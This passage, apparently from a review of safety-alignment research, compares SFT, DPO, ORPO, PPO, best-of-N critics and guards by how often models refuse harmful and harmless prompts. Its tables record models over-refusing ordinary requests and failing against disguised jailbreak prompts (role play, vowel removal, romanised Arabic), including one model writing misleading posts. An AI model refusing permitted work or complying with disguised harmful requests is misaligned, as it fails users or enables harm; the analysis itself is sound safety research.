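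Four of the selected runs used 5% refusals. Fanar needed 20%, because at 5% it refused only about 80% of harmful prompts. These results don't establish the right ratio for any model. Zbib and colleagues tried six mixtures on ALLaM, five on Fanar and three on each of the others, and didn't record how many examples each run used. A difference between two mixtures could therefore reflect the amount of training as well as the ratio.

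Results also varied at a fixed ratio. Five ALLaM runs with 20% refusals refused between 83.9% and 94.7% of harmful prompts. Four of them differed in the order of examples in the training file, but the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the model may not have seen them in that order. Zbib and colleagues treat the comparison of orderings as a null result. An earlier abstract, *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, describes what appear to be the same 130 runs and lists ordering among the things that needed careful tuning. It also proposes a recipe based on each model's starting point, which the later paper does not support.

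The selected runs were fairly stable when Zbib and colleagues repeated them with two other random seeds. Four models stayed above 90% in all three runs, and Fanar averaged 89.95%. But the researchers selected the runs using the same prompts on which they report the results. Choosing the best of many runs this way tends to overstate performance, so new prompts would probably give slightly worse figures.

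### Two ways to build the benign preference pairs

Zbib and colleagues next applied DPO to the fine-tuned models, using 10,000 harmful pairs and 10,000 benign ones. In every harmful pair, the better answer was a refusal and the worse one was a harmful answer from BeaverTails. They built the benign pairs in two ways:

- In version 1, both answers are helpful and one is better than the other.
- In version 2, the better answer is helpful and the worse one is a refusal.

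Version 2 barely reduced mistaken refusals compared with version 1, even though it includes 10,000 preference pairs in which a refusal is the rejected response and version 1 includes none. In runs with matching file labels, switching from version 1 to version 2 lowered the benign refusal rate by about one percentage point for ALLaM and Qwen 7B, left Qwen 3B's unchanged, and raised Llama's from 28.3% to 31.3%.

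The table above gives the version 2 results. Qwen 7B's refusal rate fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on benign prompts and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones, so it refused about 530 fewer benign prompts and 37 fewer harmful ones. Llama's rate rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on benign prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones, so it refused about 1,000 more benign prompts and 42 more harmful ones. ALLaM's refusal rate fell four points on harmful prompts and barely improved on benign ones.

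Oddly, three models refused fewer harmful prompts after training on 10,000 pairs in which the refusal was always the preferred response. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues found could explain this, if DPO made the refusals less likely here too. Testing this would require the log-probabilities of the refusals before and after DPO, which Zbib and colleagues do not report. Alternatively, the models may have learned to distinguish the two halves of the dataset by style. The harmful prompts were translated from English and the benign ones came from a different collection, so a model could reduce the loss without getting better at judging sensitive but harmless questions.

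Fanar has no measured version 2 result. Zbib and colleagues estimated it as 29.7/97.5 by starting from Fanar's version 1 result, 30.1/97.2, and adding the median change between versions in the other four models. The estimate is not evidence of how Fanar would respond to version 2 pairs, and they exclude it from their main comparisons.

One version 1 DPO run on Llama went badly wrong, refusing 74.8% of ordinary requests and scoring 89.3% on harmful prompts. Another run with a different file label ended at 29.5% and 94.9%. The cause is unknown because each run used only one seed and the actual order was not controlled. A developer who looked only at harmful prompts would have seen a drop of less than six points and missed the much larger rise in refusals of ordinary requests.

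### A guard that seems to remove refusals

The guard was Llama Guard 3, which can check either prompts or responses. Adding it raised the share of harmful prompts refused for all five untuned models but lowered it for four of the five after SFT. For Qwen 3B, the share fell from 92.8% to 82.4%, which means the system failed to refuse about 130 more harmful prompts.

With the guard, both refusal rates fell for Llama and the two Qwen models, and untuned Fanar's benign refusal rate dropped from 28.8% to 5.4%. A guard that only replaces answers with refusals can't lower either rate, because every existing refusal remains. Either something in the guarded system turned refusals into other responses, or the guarded and unguarded measurements differed in some other way.

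Zbib and colleagues do not say whether the guard checked prompts, answers or both, or what the system returned when the guard flagged something. The judge may have failed to recognise the block message as a refusal, but then the guard should also have lowered refusal rates on harmful prompts before SFT. Another guess is that the system let a "safe" verdict from the guard override the generator's refusal, which would fit the fall in Fanar's refusals of benign prompts. Without these details, the results are weak evidence about what a guard adds to a fine-tuned model.

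*Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's documentation for the guard, lists eight supported languages, and Arabic is not among them. According to the documentation, the guard might also increase refusals of benign prompts, as one would expect from a system that only adds blocks.

Fanar's developers use a guard built for Arabic alongside SFT and preference tuning because training "cannot guarantee safety" (*Fanar 2.0*, 2026). Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar trained the guard, described in *FanarGuard* (2025), on about 468,000 prompts with responses in Arabic and English. Some of the examples came from preference pairs, which the researchers split into separate answers. A panel of language models scored each answer for harmlessness from 1 to 5. The guard also scores cultural alignment, since an answer can be safe by general standards and still conflict with norms in Arab societies. Developers can set their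 own threshold for each score. Running this guard on the same five models would help show how much of the trouble came from using Llama Guard 3 outside its supported languages.

Zbib and colleagues also tested a detector that needs no second language model. It measures how strongly a model's internal activity points in a "refusal direction", which they found by comparing harmful and benign examples. At the threshold they calibrated for Llama, the detector gave 19.5/93.5, better on both measures than Llama's selected SFT run. The best threshold differed greatly between models, so a developer would have to calibrate the detector for each one.

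### Partial transfer to romanised Arabic

Many people type Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, a style known as Arabizi. Zbib and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to convert 730 prompts, 210 of them harmful, into Arabizi and tested the models on them before and after SFT. The harmful training prompts were all in Modern Standard Arabic.

| Model | Untuned, standard Arabic | Untuned, Arabizi | After SFT, Arabizi |
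|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 10.8/94.8 | 45.0/70.0 | 43.3/74.8 |
| Fanar | 5.8/93.3 | 3.3/43.8 | 2.5/53.3 |
| Llama | 16.0/94.3 | 49.6/83.8 | 57.1/88.6 |
| Qwen 3B | 6.0/86.2 | 14.6/22.9 | 19.6/34.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 4.0/88.6 | 8.3/30.0 | 11.2/43.3 |

SFT raised every model's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 5 to 13 percentage points, but none reached 90%. ALLaM and Llama also refused around half of the benign prompts, which means many of their refusals did not depend on whether the prompt was harmful.

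These figures are less reliable than the main results. The judge was right on only 77.5% of audited Arabizi responses, and the human annotators agreed with each other only 75% of the time. Some non-refusals may also come from models misunderstanding the question. Zbib and colleagues suspect that training on translated standard Arabic limited the transfer, but they did not train a comparison model on Arabizi written by native speakers.

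### Choosing the target before the method

Zbib and colleagues conclude that a developer should set a target first and then keep only the steps that move a particular model towards it. Their check of this is limited. They list each model's lowest benign refusal rate at three targets, but the list appears to count only SFT runs. It gives 18.6% as Qwen 7B's best result at the 90% target, although a DPO run reached 14.7/90.3. It shows no Fanar run reaching 95%, although the version 1 DPO run did.

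The next table does the same with every measured SFT, DPO and guard result. It excludes the internal detector and the refusal-only runs that had already collapsed. Each cell gives the method with the lowest benign refusal rate.

| Model | At least 85% of harmful prompts refused | At least 90% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | DPO, 16.1% | SFT mixture, 16.5% | SFT mixture, 39.9% |
| Fanar | SFT mixture, 9.4% | SFT mixture, 14.0% | DPO, 30.1% |
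| Llama | SFT + guard, 18.5% | SFT mixture, 22.0% | SFT mixture, 31.2% |
| Qwen 3B | Refusals only, ten steps, 15.7% | SFT mixture, 22.6% | SFT mixture, 30.4% |
| Qwen 7B | SFT + guard, 11.6% | DPO, 14.7% | SFT mixture, 26.1% |

For every model, the best method depends on the target, which supports the conclusion more strongly than the original list does. The table is still a poor guide to which method to use, because some of the winning margins are tiny, most cells come from a single run, and the guard results have the problem described above. It does show that no method wins at all three targets, except perhaps by luck.

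Adding the guard to fine-tuned ALLaM made both rates worse, so it would be the wrong choice however the two were weighted. For Qwen 7B, the choice between SFT and DPO depends on how much each kind of error matters. If 1 in 1,000 requests were harmful and the measured rates held, DPO would mistakenly refuse about 49,000 fewer requests per million than SFT, but would fail to refuse about 29 more harmful ones. That tradeoff might be acceptable for a homework assistant but not for a service that attracts people seeking weapons advice.

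The measured rates may not hold on other prompts, though. Untuned Fanar scored 28.8/74.7 on AraSafe and 5.8/93.3 on the standard Arabic version of the 730-prompt set. It would miss a 90% target on the first test and meet it on the second, so a developer who sets such a target has to specify which prompts it applies to.

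## One reward model used as a runtime critic and as a training signal

Zbib and colleagues compared fine-tuned generators with a guard that Meta had trained separately on other data. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of the labels from the effect of when a developer uses them. Janiak, Moska and colleagues come closer to doing so in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. They trained one reward model on preference pairs and used it both as a run-time critic that picks the best of 16 answers and as the source of rewards for PPO.

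### Six versions of LLaMA-7B

All the versions start from LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023. Janiak and colleagues first fine-tuned it on AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. The resulting model is the SFT baseline and also generates the 16 candidates for best-of-16.

They then combined instruction data with examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, choosing those in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. They used the combined data to train the reward model and to run DPO, ORPO and Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that needs only a good-or-bad label for each answer instead of paired answers. PPO used the reward model's scores. All four methods started from the SFT baseline.

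The harmful test prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, which the models had trained on, and from two datasets they had not, BeaverTails and DataAdvisor. The benign prompts came from AlpacaFarm and two other instruction sets. These are the results at temperature 1.0, a setting that gives varied answers:

| Method | Miss rate, PKU-SafeRLHF (familiar) | Miss rate, BeaverTails (shifted) | Miss rate, DataAdvisor (shifted) | Benign refusals, AlpacaFarm | Benign refusals, AlpacaEval | Benign refusals, Sequential Instructions |
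|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.4% |

(The paper's main table gives the last SFT figure as 9%, but its detailed results give 0.9%, which is much closer to the 1.3% measured at a lower temperature.)

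On familiar prompts, using the reward model as a runtime critic worked almost as well as using it for training. But on DataAdvisor's 1,000 prompts, best-of-16 let through 739 violating answers and PPO let through 20. DPO let through fewer violating answers than PPO on two of the three prompt sets and about as many on the other. ORPO was the weakest of the four training methods on all three sets, although it has done better in other comparisons.

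The low miss rates did not come from refusing everything. Only PPO's benign refusal rate stands out, at 5.2% on AlpacaEval, or about 42 of 805 prompts, compared with 11 for the SFT baseline. But these prompts are ordinary instructions, such as estimating how long it takes to paint a room, so they don't measure how often harmless requests that sound harmful are refused.

### Why ranking answers is not enough

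Best-of-16 can only return an answer that the generator has written, which limits what any critic can achieve. The system can refuse only if at least one of the 16 draws is a refusal, so it refuses at most 16 times as often as the generator does alone. If the generator refuses a particular request once in 1,000 attempts, best-of-16 will refuse it at most 1.6% of the time, even with a perfect critic.

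PPO does not have this limit. When the generator writes a safe answer during training, the reward makes similar answers more likely on later attempts. This also affects other prompts, because the same parameters produce all the answers. Over many rounds, a response that the generator rarely wrote can become its usual one.

PPO limits how far the generator drifts from the SFT baseline. Janiak and colleagues kept the KL divergence, a measure of that drift, below 6 because mistaken refusals rose steeply above that value. The 16-fold ceiling limits the divergence of best-of-16 to log 16, or about 2.8. If both figures use the same units, PPO could move the generator more than twice as far.

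### Unequal risk and critic error

The SFT baseline violated the policy on 58.1% of BeaverTails prompts, and best-of-16 had a measured miss rate of 45.3%. If every prompt carried the same 58.1% risk, the draws were independent, and the critic always found a safe answer when there was one, best-of-16 would fail only when all 16 answers were violations. The probability of that is 0.581¹⁶, or about 0.0002, which is less than one expected miss in 700 prompts.

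On DataAdvisor, the same calculation gives 0.913¹⁶, or about 23%, compared with a measured 73.9%. Even under these ideal conditions, the critic would have let through nearly a quarter of the violations.

Differences in risk between prompts can explain the gap. Suppose the generator always violates the policy on 45.3% of BeaverTails prompts and violates it 23.4% of the time on the rest, which still averages 58.1%. Sixteen draws would almost always include a safe answer for the lower-risk prompts but never for the others, so even a perfect critic would fail on 45.3% of prompts, the same as the measured rate.

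The same thing happens in mathematics. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from one benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct solution for 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Critic error could also explain the gap. If every BeaverTails prompt carried a 58.1% risk of a violating answer, a typical batch of 16 would contain six or seven safe answers. A critic that ranked a violating answer first 45.3% of the time would produce the measured result. That would be a very poor critic, but judges often accept the same bad answers. In Iyengar's data from another mathematics test, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges.

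The published table records only whether the selected answer was a violation, which isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require labeling all 16 candidates for each prompt. When the system returns a violation, the failure is due to the generator if none of the candidates is safe, and to the critic if at least one is.

The table does set a minimum for how often the critic selects a safe answer when one is available. That rate, multiplied by the share of prompts with at least one safe candidate, equals the share of prompts that get a safe answer, which is 26.1% on DataAdvisor. If every prompt carried equal risk, about 77% would have a safe candidate, and unequal risk can only lower that figure. The critic must therefore have selected a safe answer at least a third of the time when one was available, and it could have done so every time.

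Results at a lower temperature give a further clue. At temperature 0.1, the generator tends to write nearly the same answer 16 times, so most prompts are either almost always safe or almost always unsafe. The SFT baseline's miss rates were almost the same at both temperatures on the two shifted sets, but the benefit of best-of-16 was not:

| Test set | SFT, temperature 0.1 | Best-of-16, temperature 0.1 | SFT, temperature 1.0 | Best-of-16, temperature 1.0 |
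|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 17.4% | 13.3% | 19.5% | 8.0% |
| BeaverTails | 57.9% | 54.0% | 58.1% | 45.3% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.4% | 88.1% | 91.3% | 73.9% |

More varied candidates cut far more misses, even with the same critic and almost the same average risk. This suggests that a shortage of safe candidates caused much of the failure at temperature 0.1. The shortage probably still mattered at temperature 1.0, but the table doesn't show how much.

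### Drawing more answers

Drawing 160 answers instead of 16 would help if the critic were perfect and the generator sometimes wrote a safe answer, but with an imperfect critic it could make things worse.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that critic error does more harm when good answers are rare. They measure critic error by ε, the root-mean-square difference between the critic's score and an answer's true quality, over the answers the generator usually writes. They measure coverage by *C*, which is larger when the generator rarely writes good answers. If the aim is to keep only the generator's safe answers, *C* is one divided by the probability of a safe answer.

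In the worst case, any method that works from samples and critic scores falls short of the desired quality by at least

¼ √*C* · ε.

For a prompt that gets a safe answer once in 100 attempts, *C* is 100 and the shortfall is 2.5ε. This is because mistakes about rare answers barely affect the average error. A critic can be accurate on the 99 violations and still be badly wrong about the only answer that matters, the safe one.

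Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can get worse once N passes a critical point, because extra samples include more answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In one of their experiments, on school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew.

Best-of-N looks much better when the generator already writes safe answers fairly often. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe responses from best-of-10 with a safety-trained generator. Its models and tests differ from those of Janiak and colleagues, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Janiak and colleagues did not try the critic on their PPO or DPO models, although a developer would more likely use it with models like those.

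### What a rejection threshold would change

Setting a minimum score and returning a stock refusal when no response meets it removes the ceiling, because the system no longer depends on the generator to write a refusal. Janiak and colleagues did not test this, but a simple calculation shows the effect it might have.

If every answer the generator gives to a prompt violates the policy, a critic that only ranks answers always lets a violation through. Adding a threshold that wrongly passes 5% of violating answers cuts the miss rate to 5% when the generator samples one answer. With 16 samples, at least one violation passes the threshold 56% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁶), if the critic's mistakes are independent. Getting back to 5% would require a threshold that passes only about 0.3% of violating answers.

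On benign requests, by contrast, extra draws reduce errors. If the threshold wrongly rejects 10% of harmless answers, a single draw leads to a refusal 10% of the time, but 16 draws almost never do. Changing N therefore moves the operating point, much as changing the threshold does, so a developer who raises N must recalibrate the threshold. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) identifies the same growth in false acceptances on difficult prompts and proposes a sequence of calibrated thresholds to control it.

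Once an answer passes a good threshold, a higher score may add little safety. In a test reported in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026), Llama Guard 3 scored 20 responses per prompt and GPT-4 classified them as safe or unsafe. The share of safe responses rose sharply as scores approached the threshold, then levelled off at about 90%, so picking the top-scoring answer would not have removed the remaining violations.

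The reward model that Janiak and colleagues trained may be poorly suited to a threshold, both because it learned from comparisons and because it combines safety with how well an answer follows instructions. A detailed answer that violates policy could therefore outscore a curt refusal. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains separate models for helpfulness and harm, which could let a developer apply the threshold to the harm score alone.

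### The SFT baseline never saw a safety example

The largest confound is that Janiak and colleagues fine-tuned the SFT baseline only on ordinary instructions, while the reward model and the other training methods also used safety data. The fall from 91.3% to 2.4% on DataAdvisor therefore combines the effect of DPO with the effect of training on safety data, and doesn't show that DPO beats SFT on refusals. Zbib and colleagues found that SFT on a mixture that included refusals could raise several models' refusal rates on harmful prompts above 90%.

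Janiak and colleagues defend the design as a way to isolate what safety preference data adds during alignment. To test refusal SFT, they would also have needed a model fine-tuned on the safe answer from each PKU-SafeRLHF pair.

ORPO is the closest to that missing model, since its loss includes SFT on the preferred answers. The September 2025 preprint of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* notes that the SFT term gave ORPO no safety benefit, and both versions suggest that it may explain why ORPO generalised poorly. That explanation is only a guess, because ORPO also has a preference term and ran with its own learning rate and other settings.

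The confound matters less for the comparison between best-of-16 and PPO, because both used the reward model trained on safety data. But it means the critic had to choose among answers from a generator with no safety training, an especially hard case for best-of-N.

### A second model and the reliability of the judge

An appendix repeats part of the experiment on Qwen2, a model from Alibaba. It leaves out PPO and best-of-16, so it can't confirm the main comparison. At temperature 1.0, the miss rates were:

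| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4% | 60.3% (probable correction) | 83.4% |
| DPO | 7.3% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
| KTO | 1.7% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

For SFT, the paper reports 0.4% on BeaverTails and a benign refusal rate of 60.3% on Sequential Instructions. The two numbers are probably swapped, because the paper's separate table of differences between test sets fits them the other way round. The other three methods all had benign refusal rates of 1.5% or lower.

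KTO beat DPO on all three sets, the reverse of the LLaMA-7B result. ORPO was again the weakest of the preference methods. DPO's lead on LLaMA-7B is therefore weak evidence that it would win on another model.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the answers by comparing each with a reference answer. In a check on 160 prompts, three human annotators agreed with it 98.4% of the time on misses and 100% on benign refusals. But the annotators reviewed answers from four other, mostly much larger models, including the judge itself. If those models rarely broke the policy, high agreement would have been easy.

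Janiak and colleagues also compared the judge with other language models. They agreed on safety at least 97.5% of the time, but the listed criteria are those used for harmless prompts, so this check may not have included any harmful ones. On benign refusals, GPT-4o agreed with the judge at least 98.8% of the time for Qwen2's answers. For LLaMA-7B's answers, the judge was compared only with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed just 52% to 55% of the time. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with GPT-4o about as often, so GPT-4o-mini may have been unreliable rather than the judge.

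On DataAdvisor, best-of-16 and PPO are 72 percentage points apart, so errors of a few points would not reverse their order. Such errors could easily reverse the order of PPO and DPO, which differ by four prompts in 1,000.

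## Three training objectives compared on the same three models

ORPO was the weakest preference method in the LLaMA-7B experiment, but it did far better in a later one. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training the same three models: SFT, SFT on answers that open with written safety reasoning, and ORPO. ORPO had the lowest miss rate in all six comparisons, although one gap is too small to mean much. The researchers also looked for the parts of the models that produce refusals.

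The models were Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Nguyen and colleagues started from base versions, so that refusals would come mainly from their own training and not from the companies' safety work. (Qwen3-8B may be an exception. They describe it as a reasoning model whose thinking mode they could switch on and off, which suggests some earlier tuning.)

### Training a model to reason before it refuses

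The training data came from Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, tests whether refusals depend on reasoning. In safety-trained models, they disabled some of the attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, choosing those whose activity best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning question was right. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activity could then no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, but they still separated safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly.

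Hu and colleagues have at best suggestive evidence for their conclusion that the models refuse without working out why a request is harmful. Even before they disabled anything, the classifiers could separate safe from unsafe answers in the earliest layers, so this separation was a much easier task and more likely to still work afterwards.

Their remedy was to train models on answers that explain the decision first. The data contain 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and 4,000 prompts from BeaverTails. GPT-4o wrote a passage of reasoning *r* to go before each final answer *a*. The loss is still the SFT loss, applied to both parts:

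loss = −log π(*r* | *x*) − log π(*a* | *x*, *r*)

The second term trains the model to write an answer that fits its reasoning, so it should be more likely to refuse after classifying a request as harmful. On Llama-2-7B, adding safety reasoning cut the average miss rate across several kinds of attack from 25.99% to 7.57%, with almost no change in general ability.

But the model learns only to imitate the reasoning, so it can copy the style and still reach the wrong verdict. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, Llama was prompted to pose as an influencer and hint that a public figure had joined the January 6 crowd. The model reasoned that the request was for creative, persuasive content and therefore safe, then wrote the posts.

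The reasoning and the answer can also disagree. Hu and colleagues attribute about 15% of failures to such mismatches, including sound reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. They added a form of DPO that puts more weight on the reasoning or the answer, whichever differs more in harmfulness between the chosen and rejected responses. Nguyen and colleagues did not use this form.

### Miss rates and benign refusals

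WildJailbreak supplied 2,000 harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. StrongREJECT supplied 420 prompts, 60 of them direct requests and the rest in six disguises, such as role play or text with the vowels removed. The benign refusal rates come from XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

| Model | Training | Misses, WildJailbreak | Misses, StrongREJECT | Benign refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
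| Llama-3.1-8B | None (base) | 55.5% | 65.5% | 6.0% |
| | SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None (base) | 59.1% | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| | SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | None (base) | 51.2% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| | SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
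| | SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Plain SFT did badly on benign prompts even though four-fifths of its examples were ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Probably few of those instructions sound dangerous, so a model can fit the data by refusing anything that sounds dangerous, including XSTest's harmless prompts. In *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, Li, Wu and Liu (2026) compared SFT and DPO using equal amounts of training data. SFT had fewer misses on three of four models but refused 13.6% to 66.8% of benign prompts, compared with 3.6% to 10.8% for DPO.

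Adding reasoning reduced benign refusals on all three models and cut StrongREJECT misses sharply on Llama and Gemma. It made much less difference on WildJailbreak, where misses fell by 2.5 points on Llama and 5.6 on Gemma and rose slightly on Qwen. According to an appendix to the paper, reasoning reduced misses the most, but in the main results ORPO reduced them more.

On Llama, ORPO beat both kinds of SFT on all three tests. For Gemma, the choice depends on which error matters more. ORPO missed about 68 of the 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 772 for SFT with reasoning, but it refused 79 of the 250 safe prompts, compared with two. On Qwen, ORPO beat SFT with reasoning by about two of the 420 StrongREJECT prompts.

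Nguyen and colleagues measured the two errors differently. They used Llama Guard 3 to check whether each reply to a harmful prompt contained harmful content, so a confused or irrelevant reply counts as a successful block. For benign prompts, they searched replies for stock refusal phrases, and they acknowledge that their list is incomplete. Gemma's 0.8% refusal rate could be too low if reasoning training led the model to word its refusals differently.

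### The training data did not match

Nguyen and colleagues say they held the training data fixed and varied only the objective. That is roughly true of the two kinds of SFT, which used the same 20,000 prompts. ORPO requires a rejected answer for every prompt, so they returned to the original BeaverTails dataset to build the pairs and ended up with 11,179 prompts.

This set cannot contain all 16,000 benign Alpaca prompts. If it includes all 4,000 BeaverTails prompts used for SFT, it can include fewer than half of the benign ones, and the description suggests it includes none of them.

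If all of ORPO's data came from BeaverTails, ORPO received much more safety training than SFT. Each run made three passes through its data, with 128 examples per update. Counting repeats, SFT processed 12,000 safety examples in about 469 updates, while ORPO would have processed about 33,500 in about 262 updates. ORPO's lower miss rates could come from its objective, the extra safety data, or both.

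ORPO refused fewer harmless prompts than plain SFT on all three models, even though its training data lacked benign examples. That lack should have made it refuse more, as happened when Zbib and colleagues trained on refusals alone. The lower rate may be because many of the preferred answers in BeaverTails are safe replies rather than refusals, but the paper doesn't report how many. Running SFT on only the preferred answers from the 11,179 pairs would show how much of ORPO's advantage came from the data.

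### Capability

Nguyen and colleagues tested general ability with 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They report the scores only as baselines for a later experiment on steering the models' internal activity. Some models have more than one score because the steering software changed the results even when set to zero.

| Model | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
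| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.5–55.0% | 41.0–43.0% | 45.0–48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5–59.0% | 64.5% | 49.5–57.0% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so Llama after ORPO was barely better than chance. That is a reason for caution about its miss rates, because a model that has lost much of its ability may also be less able to write a useful harmful answer. But the paper gives no score for any base model, so we can't tell from these figures how much capability training removed.

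They are also too noisy to rank the objectives, because with 200 questions the margin of error is about seven points either way. Reasoning gave the lowest score on Gemma and the highest on Qwen. Gemma may have lost some points because of its answer format, since in one example it began reasoning when the question asked for only a letter.

### Finding the parts that cause a refusal

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, a block that transforms the information held at each token. Their outputs add to a running set of numbers called the residual stream, which passes to the next layer. Nguyen and colleagues call the parts that produce a refusal a refusal circuit, and they searched for it with 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts:

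1. They ran the model on both prompts in a pair and recorded its internal activity.
2. They ran the harmful prompt again, but replaced the activity at one layer with the activity from the harmless prompt. This is activation patching. If the model became less inclined to refuse, that layer was helping to cause the refusal.
3. They took the five layers with the largest effects and used a faster approximation, based on gradients, to pick out the most important attention heads.
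4. They patched those heads and the layers' MLPs one at a time to measure their actual effects, because the approximation sometimes gets even the direction wrong.

The effect of patching a part was measured using the gap between the model's scores for its most likely refusal word and its most likely compliant word. Suppose the refusal word scores 6 points higher on the harmful prompt and 4 points lower on the harmless one, a difference of 10 points between the prompts. If patching one part cuts the lead on the harmful prompt from 6 to 1, the change is 5 of those 10 points, so the effect is 0.5. A negative effect means that the part was suppressing refusal.

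In Llama after SFT, the largest effect was −0.33, from a single attention head near the end of the model. After training with reasoning, one MLP had an effect of 0.90, and after ORPO the effects were spread across several MLPs. In Gemma, both SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47, while after training with reasoning some parts promoted refusal and others suppressed it. In Qwen, MLPs dominated under all three objectives.

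Nguyen and colleagues also calculated a refusal direction for each model, which is the average difference in its activity between harmful and harmless prompts. On all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after training with reasoning. This is the clearest evidence that reasoning changes how a model refuses. The difference could come from the training data as easily as from the objective, since only the examples used for training with reasoning contained any reasoning.

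Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a circuit's layout explains which attacks succeed, an account that fits Llama but not Gemma. They argue that attention heads are sensitive to wording, so a model whose refusals rely on them is easier to fool with role play and similar disguises. Gemma's SFT and ORPO circuits were both evenly spread, yet the SFT model missed 31.0% of StrongREJECT prompts and the ORPO model missed none. Something that these measurements don't capture must account for the difference.

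### Can one method satisfy all three conditions?

Nguyen and colleagues propose three conditions for safe training: refusal should not depend on a few fragile parts, pushing a model towards safety should not reduce its capability, and developers should be able to correct its behaviour with small, local edits. They argue that none of the three objectives meets all three conditions, and call this a trilemma.

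The evidence comes mainly from steering, which adds a multiple of the refusal direction to the model's activations while it writes. On Llama, even moderate steering destroyed capability, with the SFT model's MMLU score falling from 35.5% to zero. Steering did much less damage to Gemma. Steering the reasoning model towards refusal cut its WildJailbreak misses from 36.0% to 17.2% on a sample of 250 prompts and hardly changed its MMLU score.

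Steering Gemma's ORPO model away from refusal also worked fairly well. Benign refusals fell from 31.6% to 20.4%, misses rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%, and MMLU stayed at about 45%. This model comes close to meeting all three conditions but fails on local edits, because steering a single attention head slightly increased benign refusals.

That failure may follow from the definitions. If refusal is spread evenly over many parts, changing one of them should have little effect, so the conditions on fragile parts and local edits are hard to satisfy together whatever the training method. A developer willing to steer whole layers has less reason to worry about the trilemma. The capability condition is also narrower than it sounds. The experiments test how steering affects capability, but without base scores they can't test how the original training affected it.

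The claim therefore describes nine trained models, not a general limit on training. Even those measurements vary between runs. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice under matched conditions, its responses to 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance.

### Why ORPO looks better here

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* compared ORPO with different methods on different tests:

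| | Nguyen and colleagues | Janiak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main starting model | Three base models from 2024 and 2025 | LLaMA-7B (2023), after SFT on ordinary instructions |
| ORPO training data | Safe and unsafe answers from BeaverTails, probably without ordinary instructions | PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and ordinary instructions |
| Alternatives to ORPO | Two kinds of SFT, both with safety examples | DPO, KTO, PPO, and SFT without safety examples |
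| Unfamiliar harmful prompts | WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT | BeaverTails and DataAdvisor |
| Judge of misses | Llama Guard 3, which classifies content | Llama-3.1-70B, which compares each answer with a reference |
| Weight on ORPO's preference term | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The rankings are consistent. ORPO beat SFT in both experiments, and it came last among the preference methods in the only experiment that included others. Nguyen and colleagues did not train a model with DPO, KTO or PPO, which might also have beaten ORPO on their tests.

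The difference in miss rates is harder to explain. ORPO missed 3.4% of disguised requests on Gemma, but 41.6% of BeaverTails prompts on LLaMA-7B. Newer models, more closely related training data and a different judge could each have contributed, since the two experiments differed in all three. BeaverTails also supplied the training data in one experiment but was an unfamiliar test in the other.

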